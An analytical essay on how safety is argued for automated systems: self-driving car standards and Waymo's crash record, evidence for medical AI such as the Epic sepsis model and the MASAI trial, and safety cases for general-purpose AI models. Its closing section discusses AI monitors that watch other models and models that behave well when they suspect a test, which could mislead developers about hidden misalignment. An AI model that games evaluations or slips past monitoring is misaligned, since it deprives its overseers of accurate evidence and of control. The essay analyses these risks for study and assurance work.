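An automated system must be at least as safe overall as a "competent and careful human driver". Official guidance on what this means is still being prepared. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, under which each manufacturer would explain its own method of applying the standard and no method would be presumed better than another. A manufacturer could compare its car with crash data from a population of drivers, with a model of one driver or with a list of good behaviours.

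The choice of which human driver model to compare a self-driving car with could matter a lot. Some models assume that the driver does nothing until a danger appears and then brakes as hard as possible. Careful people also slow down before anything has gone wrong, for example beside parked cars near a school, so a car could outperform the model and still be less careful than they are.

### Who judges the safety case

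Where approval is compulsory, a national authority audits the management system, checks whether the simulations are credible and assesses the safety case. It can also run its own tests. According to a European Commission proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios for these tests based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. This is a good way to check the claims but a poor way to find hazards the manufacturer overlooked, just as a night test with dummies in dark clothes couldn't show the effect of reflective strips.

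Someone independent must also review the safety case, but the January draft didn't specify whether that person had to come from outside the company. Once one country has approved a model, the others that apply the regulation accept the approval, so pedestrians in one country may depend on how carefully an assessor in another did the work.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers in the United States, says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. The Alliance opposes review before deployment, so it has an interest in saying this. But if it is even partly right, authorities may approve long documents that they can't properly challenge, as happened with the Nimrod.

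### Careful and competent, by law

Britain has put a similar standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport judges this with the help of a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

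The government published draft principles for consultation in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. It argues that this is stricter than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. It also says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that British requirements beyond the UN rules would delay cars that could save lives.

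In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. People in government workshops became more accepting once they understood that the standard was higher than average. They also tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does, and rarely by how often the driver crashes, so crash statistics alone would not show that a car meets the standard as most people understand it.

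### Selling first in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which must be objective so that a company can test its car and know whether it complies. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can investigate defects and require recalls once vehicles are on the road, while states set their own conditions for testing and operation.

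The American government supported the UN rules but doesn't have to apply them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't adopt a global regulation tells the UN why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. NHTSA is working on new guidance for developers instead, and an outline listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes a possible chapter on safety cases.

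Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer NHTSA to audit manufacturers' documents and concentrate on cars already in use. It also points out that American courts can make companies hand over internal documents, so a frank list of remaining doubts could become evidence against the company after a crash, a problem European regulators rarely face. The Alliance wants legal protection for such analyses. Without it, lawyers will probably press engineers to leave out the doubts that a reviewer most needs to see.

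### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence from use comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without anyone behind the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that federal law requires, and the mileage from the company. Their peer-reviewed paper found:

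| Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash with a serious or fatal injury | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The Department for Transport also cites reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The count sensibly includes crashes that were someone else's fault, because a good driver avoids some of those too.

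The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Waymo had two, while human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance. A fleet that averaged seven over that distance would still have a 3% chance of having two or fewer. There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than average drivers, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

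A second study, by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers, reductions of 88% and 92%. Insurance claims depend less on whether anyone called the police, but partly on who was to blame, so the two studies have different weaknesses. They also share an important weakness, because Waymo supplied data for both and its employees helped write them.

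### Objections to the comparison

The Waymo comparison uses average drivers, but the standard in British law is careful and competent drivers. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as average drivers. An 85% reduction from the average would then be a 70% reduction from careful and competent drivers. But at the lower end of the interval, a 39% reduction from the average, Waymo's cars would have 22% more serious crashes than careful and competent drivers.

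Waymo has tried to meet this objection by simulating an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the ideal driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the simulation and on a model of human reactions. Reconstructing human drivers' fatal crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

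Critics also suspect that Waymo drives on easier roads. The comparison accounts for much of any such difference by matching cities and road types, and taxis spend a lot of time in busy centres, where crashes are more frequent than elsewhere in the city. It can't match everything, such as the weather on each trip. It also provides little evidence about motorways, where Waymo began taking public passengers only in late 2025.

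Under-reporting has the opposite effect, making human drivers look safer than they are, because people often don't tell the police about minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own. Waymo's researchers correct for this using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If Waymo's rate were 30% of the recorded human rate, the correction would increase the estimated reduction from 70% to about 80%. The result for serious injuries is more convincing, because few such crashes go unreported.

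The software also changed repeatedly during those 56.7 million miles, so the record combines results from successive versions, and the current one has driven only part of the distance. Waymo can reply that it tests every release and that its overall results have stayed good. That supports confidence in how the company develops software, but an individual update can still introduce a dangerous fault.

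Self-driving cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, average drivers would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet that was only as safe as them would have a 54% chance of having no deaths over that distance. Over 127 million miles, the chance would still be 25%. The cars' lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, unless their rare failures are unusually deadly.

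Independent researchers could settle some of these arguments if they had better data. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well as crashes, since crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval for a streamlined version of its crash-reporting rules, intended to reduce the burden on companies.

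None of this evidence applies to other companies. A new operator with different sensors and software can't use Waymo's record as evidence for its own vehicles.

### What a good average missed

In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing stopped school buses. Some happened after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

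The crash studies could not have revealed that the taxis were passing stopped school buses, because the taxis hadn't hit anyone. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, but it endangers any child who steps out. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the events that manufacturers must report under the UN rules include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain. Passing a bus without incident may not fall into any of those categories. The school district noticed because its buses have cameras.

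An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 Waymo vehicles that could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had found 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. These collisions barely affect an injury rate, but they show that the software had trouble with a class of objects that human drivers usually see and avoid.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model showed an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time.

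Both sides could be right. The taxi may have reacted faster than any person could, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. Whether the taxi met the standard of a careful and competent driver depends on whether the standard applies to reaction time or to the speed beforehand, and the proposed UN guidance would let the manufacturer choose.

### How much safer, and who decides

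Before Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted less strict standards.

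The case for a modest standard is that delay also causes deaths. If a car is 20% safer than the drivers it would replace, more people die each year it is kept off the road. This argument is persuasive when the 20% is well established and the car replaces those drivers. A driverless taxi that attracts passengers from buses, or makes trips that people would not otherwise have made, could increase crashes even if it is safer per mile than an average driver. Britain's second requirement, that roads become safer overall, covers this possibility, but the first doesn't.

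An overall figure can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 80 are in vehicles and 20 are on foot. If automated cars cut deaths in vehicles to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths to 25, total deaths would fall by 45% while pedestrian deaths rose by 25%. The passengers, unlike the pedestrians, would have chosen the technology and gained from it. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart discussed this as a question of equity. A regulator could require that no major group of road users become less safe, but it would need enough data on each group to check.

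In Britain a minister decides whether a self-driving car is safe enough, and must assess the performance of automated vehicles every year. In the European Union an approval authority decides, and it may be in another country. In the United States the company largely decides for itself, subject to state rules, and federal officials step in if they find a defect. In the Consumer Reports survey, 52% of adults wanted local government to keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars may use local roads, and 21% did not.

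## Medicine

Medical researchers can test an AI system by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it and comparing their outcomes. This avoids much of the argument over Waymo's crash data, where researchers had to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets, and critics can object that the trips weren't alike. But medical researchers rarely run such trials, and most medical AI reaches patients on weaker evidence.

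### From stored data to patients

Evidence about medical AI forms a ladder, from tests on old records up to the health of patients:

| What researchers measure | Why a good result may not lead to the next one |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored data | Another hospital has different patients, equipment and records |
| Accuracy at a new hospital | Clinicians may ignore correct output or follow wrong output |
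| Effect on clinicians' decisions | The extra diagnoses may not lead to treatment that helps |
| Effect on patients | |

Mammography software shows how long it can take to get good evidence on whether a medical tool helps. In 1998, American regulators approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and its use spread quickly after Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. In 2015, 17 years after the approval, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a large comparison of about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with such software and 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Those who worked both ways found a smaller share when they had the software. The study wasn't randomised, but it gave no sign that the software helped.

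### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so early treatment matters. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported that the model had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

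In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It scored 0.63. They also counted what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at one of the thresholds Epic recommended:

- Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them (33%).
- It flagged 6,971 stays altogether, so only 12% of its alerts were correct.
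- Just 183 of the alerts concerned patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

The last figure matters most for patients, because an alert adds little when doctors are already treating the person. Staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected it. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), measured this effect. The model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it did little better than chance.

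Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that hospitals tune the model before they use it. In 2022 it released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. That advice is sensible, but it gives each hospital a different model, which needs its own test.

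Patients can still benefit from a score with poor accuracy. An emergency department in Cleveland randomised 598 patients to usual care or to usual care with alerts from Epic's score, which went to staff including a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the usual-care group, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small, and much of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist's involvement. It supports using the alerts this way in that department, but provides little evidence about hospitals that only switch them on.

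### A trial with 105,934 women

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an alternative in which, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

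The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in January 2026. I have added the number of cancers found at screening, from an earlier report on the trial, and converted the rates of interval cancer to numbers of women:

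| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces them. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so with an upper limit of 18%, AI narrowly met their standard.

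The rise in sensitivity may be less of an improvement than it looks. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers were probably tumours that the next screening would have caught, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise sensitivity, and it isn't yet possible to tell from the trial how many there were of each.

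ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline. The trial found 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, but this difference could be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively. The article also cites the trial's earlier findings that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised cancer detection by 29%. Where radiologists are scarce, saving that much work without a large rise in interval cancers is a strong argument for the system.

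The trial is far better evidence than any accuracy score because it tested radiologists using AI in actual screening. If AI made some of them less careful, as it did in laboratory experiments, the results already include the harm. But the trial used one AI product in one country's screening programme, and it hasn't shown an effect on deaths, which would take many more years.

### How American regulators clear a device

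The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over 1,000 devices that use AI. Nearly all came through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same purpose, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. High-risk devices need a fuller review of their own evidence, and new types of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route.

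Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves manufacturers from proving again what people already know about that type of device. But the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for the earlier device, which may itself have entered the market by comparison. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations without any single drop looking serious. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found in 2023 that more than a third of cleared AI devices had been compared directly with an earlier device that didn't use AI.

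Few manufacturers have run trials. Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that they were planned before the data were collected, and 12 were randomised, equal to about 1% of all the devices. A program that makes a scan less grainy may not need a trial, but the case for one is stronger when a program tells a doctor whether to operate.

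Retraining creates another difficulty, since a cleared model may soon be out of date. The FDA now lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The protocol sets the tests and pass marks in advance. If a retrained model fails, the manufacturer must not release it. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, as long as the device keeps its authorised use. Extending the device to a new group of patients may require a new application.

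This approach handles retraining well if the tests are strict and the manufacturer can't keep trying until a model passes. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tests 20 of them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data each time.

### British and EU rules

In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an independent assessor, and every medical device needs a clinical evaluation. That evaluation can draw on published studies and data from similar devices, so it doesn't guarantee that the device itself was tested in a trial. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which according to Kelly include declared accuracy figures, representative data, risk management and monitoring after sale. "EU Digital Omnibus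 on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028.

Great Britain kept rules based on older EU directives. These place a good deal of medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, though the regulator plans to move much of it into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use. England's health service also requires both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that installs it to write a clinical safety case. Neither American clearance nor the EU certificate requires a hospital to write one, though the hospital is often the only party that knows how its staff will use the system.

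Safety cases don't remove the difficulty with learned components. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) point out in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* that regulators devised their frameworks for traditional software. The review, by NHS Digital, the University of York and two health technology companies, considered whether AMLAS could help fill this gap.

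### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), doctors gradually do less:

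| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| All later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

If doctors found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three (3/n) would put the error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, the limit would be 0.6%, or about one prescription in 167.

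To move to the pilot's next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%, compared with about 7% for 25 in 500. Some disagreements will be matters of taste, since dermatologists don't all choose the same cream, so the state needs to know what each one was about.

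Doctors' agreement with the AI can also hide mistakes, because they may defer to it (automation bias) and can't notice anything that the photos and questionnaire leave out. The test would be better if doctors wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

These limits seem reasonable for ordinary errors. The wrong acne cream usually causes irritation or does nothing, and the patient can stop using it. Without the AI, some patients would wait months for an appointment or get no treatment. But the limits give weak protection against rare, serious harms. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoid creams during pregnancy. If ten of the first 500 patients were pregnant and the AI handled all ten correctly, it could still be wrong for a quarter of pregnant patients.

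The monthly sample is even weaker. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 people a month and makes a serious error with five of them. A 10% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the five. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch harms that patients notice, but a patient may not realise that a spot the AI treated as acne was something else.

In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Although that is far more than 500 patients, the tests belong on the lowest rung of the ladder unless the cases resemble the people who now use the app. The adviser also hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and the company is exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills can cause blood clots in women with certain risk factors. A clean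 record with acne creams would be almost irrelevant to the decision to add contraceptives, and even 500 clean contraceptive prescriptions couldn't rule out a rate of one dangerous mistake per 200 patients.

An earlier Utah pilot covers drugs where mistakes can do more harm. It lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is an easier decision, but errors would be spread over many drugs, most of them taken by only a few of the patients. After about three months,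 the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. This is only mildly reassuring, because an incident has to be noticed before anyone can report it.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the renewal pilot in effect gives a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), says the state doesn't endorse the product. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives Nolla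 a reason to be careful but isn't evidence that the AI is safe.

The published stages also have no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have otherwise. The state could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning volunteers to the AI or to a doctor on a video call and comparing their skin after three months.

### The argument behind a diagnosis

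Published studies of medical AI usually report results and leave readers to work out the argument for trusting the system. Chiara Picardi and colleagues at the University of York tried to make that argument explicit for a system built by DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which reads retinal scans and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, by Picardi and Habli, describes building an assurance case for the system. They wanted to expose sources of uncertainty and give proper weight to the clinical context, whereas developers tend to concentrate on beating a performance measure.

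In the original 2018 study, the system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw the same scans. The conclusion that it can refer patients as well as an expert depends on several premises:

- The 997 patients resemble those the clinic will see.
- The reference diagnoses are correct.
- Experts in a real clinic have no useful information beyond the scan.
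- The errors do no more harm than the experts' errors.
- The clinic uses the same type of scanner.

Experts normally have more information, such as the patient's notes. The developers also showed that the system's accuracy depends heavily on the scanner. Its error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6% on scans from another manufacturer's machine. The system has one network that maps the tissues in the scan and another that makes the diagnosis from the map. Retraining only the mapping network reduced the error rate to 3.4%. A hospital that knew only the 5.5% figure could have bought the system for the wrong scanner and sent nearly half its patients to the wrong queue.

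### Three promises

Kelly would have the developer state such conditions as promises that a hospital can check. The proposal builds on Jacovi and colleagues' idea of trust as a contract, though it isn't a legal contract and doesn't settle who is liable. There are three promises:

| Promise | Evidence | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the system's stated probabilities match what happens | Overall accuracy and calibration | Either gets materially worse than at deployment |
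| Scope and equity: it works for the patients it is meant for | The same measures for each group, such as by age, sex or ethnicity | A group's results get materially worse |
| Shift and uncertainty: it signals when a case is unfamiliar | Measures of uncertainty, and how often it declines to answer | These measures move materially from their original level |

The developer supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. They check again every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. After a breach, the hospital can have the model retrained, exclude a group of patients or suspend the system.

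Calibration is the least familiar of these measures. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% chance of illness and 70 of them fall ill, a gap of 10 percentage points. It gives another 300 patients a 20% chance and 54 of them (18%) fall ill, a gap of 2 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of patients, is 4 points and is called the expected calibration error. Kelly's own example, a model that helps to screen patients for a Danish online mental health service, had an error of 4.1% on a similar measure, using data from 1,068 patients.

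Good calibration isn't enough. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave everyone a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so Kelly is right to ask for accuracy too. The promise about unfamiliar cases is harder to keep. Kelly suggests that the model could pass a case to a clinician when its uncertainty is higher than it was for 95% of the validation cases. That works only if uncertainty rises on unfamiliar cases. In the Danish example it rose as the researchers added errors to the data, but a new population of patients could differ in ways that make the model wrong without raising its uncertainty.

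Kelly also defines a breach as a change from the system's performance at deployment, and leaves hospitals to decide how large a change is material. A model that performed poorly for older patients at deployment could stay equally poor without a breach, unless the hospital had set a minimum standard before buying it. All three promises could also be kept without making anyone healthier, because none of them covers what clinicians do with the system's output. A hospital that introduces a system ward by ward could test whether it improves patients' health by choosing the order at random and comparing patients on wards that have it with patients on wards that don't have it yet.

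## General-purpose AI models

A hospital can test a sepsis model ward by ward because everyone agrees what the model is for, but a large language model has no agreed purpose. The same model may be able to search a power station's documents, suggest a diagnosis to a radiologist and break into a computer network, although nobody designed it specifically for any of these tasks. With access to tools such as a web browser, it can also work as an agent, carrying out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision.

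### No fixed function, domain or standard of proof

Engineers usually find hazards by asking how a system could fail at its job. SMIRK's job is to brake for pedestrians, so it can miss one or brake when nobody is there. Developers train a language model to predict text. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they discover what else it can do only afterwards. Some of the worst hazards arise when the model competently does what a user asks, such as helping them attack a hospital's computers. The main claim in a safety case for such a model therefore tends to be negative, for example that the model gives no serious help to cyberattackers, and the case needs a claim like this for every harm that somebody has thought of.

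Statistical evidence is less reliable for general-purpose models because they have no bounded operating domain. The 3/p rule requires a random sample of the demands a system will meet, and nobody can describe everything that people will type into a chatbot. Some users will also look for inputs that make it fail. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate measured on ordinary users would greatly underestimate this risk.

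A hospital that uses a model for one task can restore a domain by restricting the model's inputs and what its output can affect. It could then write a fairly ordinary safety case. But Lee and colleagues note that the hospital doesn't control whether the company behind the model updates it, so the hospital's evidence may describe a version it no longer uses.

General-purpose AI models also have no settled standard of proof. Aviation has a standard of one failure in a billion hours, and the MASAI trial fixed an acceptable margin in advance. According to Lee and colleagues, developers of AI systems often argue instead that a system is no worse than an existing one or than people, even though nobody certified that baseline. Small declines can add up under this approach, as they can under "substantial equivalence" for medical devices.

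Researchers disagree even about which harms to count. An influential 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who should decide.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Much of the later work on safety cases for these models builds on Clymer and colleagues' paper. Developers mainly use three types of argument:

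- Inability: the model can't do the harm, even with a skilled person trying to get it to. The evidence comes from tests of dangerous skills.
- Safeguards: the model could do the harm, but something prevents it, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or limits on what an agent can access. The evidence comes from people who try to defeat the safeguards.
- Trust: the model could do the harm and might get past the safeguards, but it won't try. The evidence comes from how developers trained it and how it behaves.

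An inability argument is the simplest, but it stops holding as models improve. Barrett and colleagues put confidence in one part of a cyber-misuse case at about 20%, which suggests how hard it is to make such a case convincing. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for putting test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

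If a model might misbehave, safeguards have to work against it as well as its users. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has been tracking how well this can work. Its researchers find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

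Trust is the hardest of the three to establish, because the claim covers situations nobody has tested. Tools for reading a model's internal activity may help, but they aren't yet reliable enough to justify trust on their own.

### A published example

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, combines all three in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It isn't called a safety case, but its section on misalignment has the structure of one. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The eight main claims are roughly these:

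| Claim | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably can't do much harm covertly | Inability |
| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm | Trust |
| 3. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, present in all situations, is very unlikely | Trust |
| 4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts causes little expected harm | Trust |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | Safeguards |
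| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one if claim 3 were wrong | Safeguards |
| 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient | Completeness of the hazard list |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low | Trust in the people who build it |

Claim 7 is the premise that Rushby wants every argument about hazards to include. Claim 6 is noticeably weak, so a lot depends on claim 3. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

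That step is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence don't share a weakness. Suppose two of them each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the other two 35%. If they are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is about 0.5%. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could mislead people about both earlier and current models. If there is a 10% chance of this, already counted in each 20%, the chance that all four are wrong rises to about 1.4%. The percentages are invented to illustrate a real problem, since Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

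*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report with a similar purpose, called the risk from the models then in use "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Extending the conclusion to new models requires separate evidence that they resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the risk.

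### Is release the wrong place to start?

Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work has borrowed the name "safety case" but left out most of the method. The researchers involved justify using safety cases by pointing to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The published cases for AI models mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and they rely on testers not having found it doing anything too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step.

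The difference affects which hazards anyone can still remove. Before training, a developer can take material about dangerous weapons out of the data, or reject a design that would hide the model's reasoning. After training, the developer may have to rely on safeguards around a model that already has the knowledge. In their sample argument, Feakins and colleagues ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for each of two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and one that deceives its developers about its aims.

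The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have a reasonable reply, parts of which the critics quote. Clymer and colleagues say that they focus on deployment decisions, and that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps across a system's life. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, at AISI, mention actions during development and suggest a separate safety case for the first stage of training. On this view, the early papers started with one urgent decision and left room for the rest. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and that decision needs an argument even if earlier decisions were poor.

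Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but consider them too thin. They also object that a separate case for each stage would split up decisions that affect one another.

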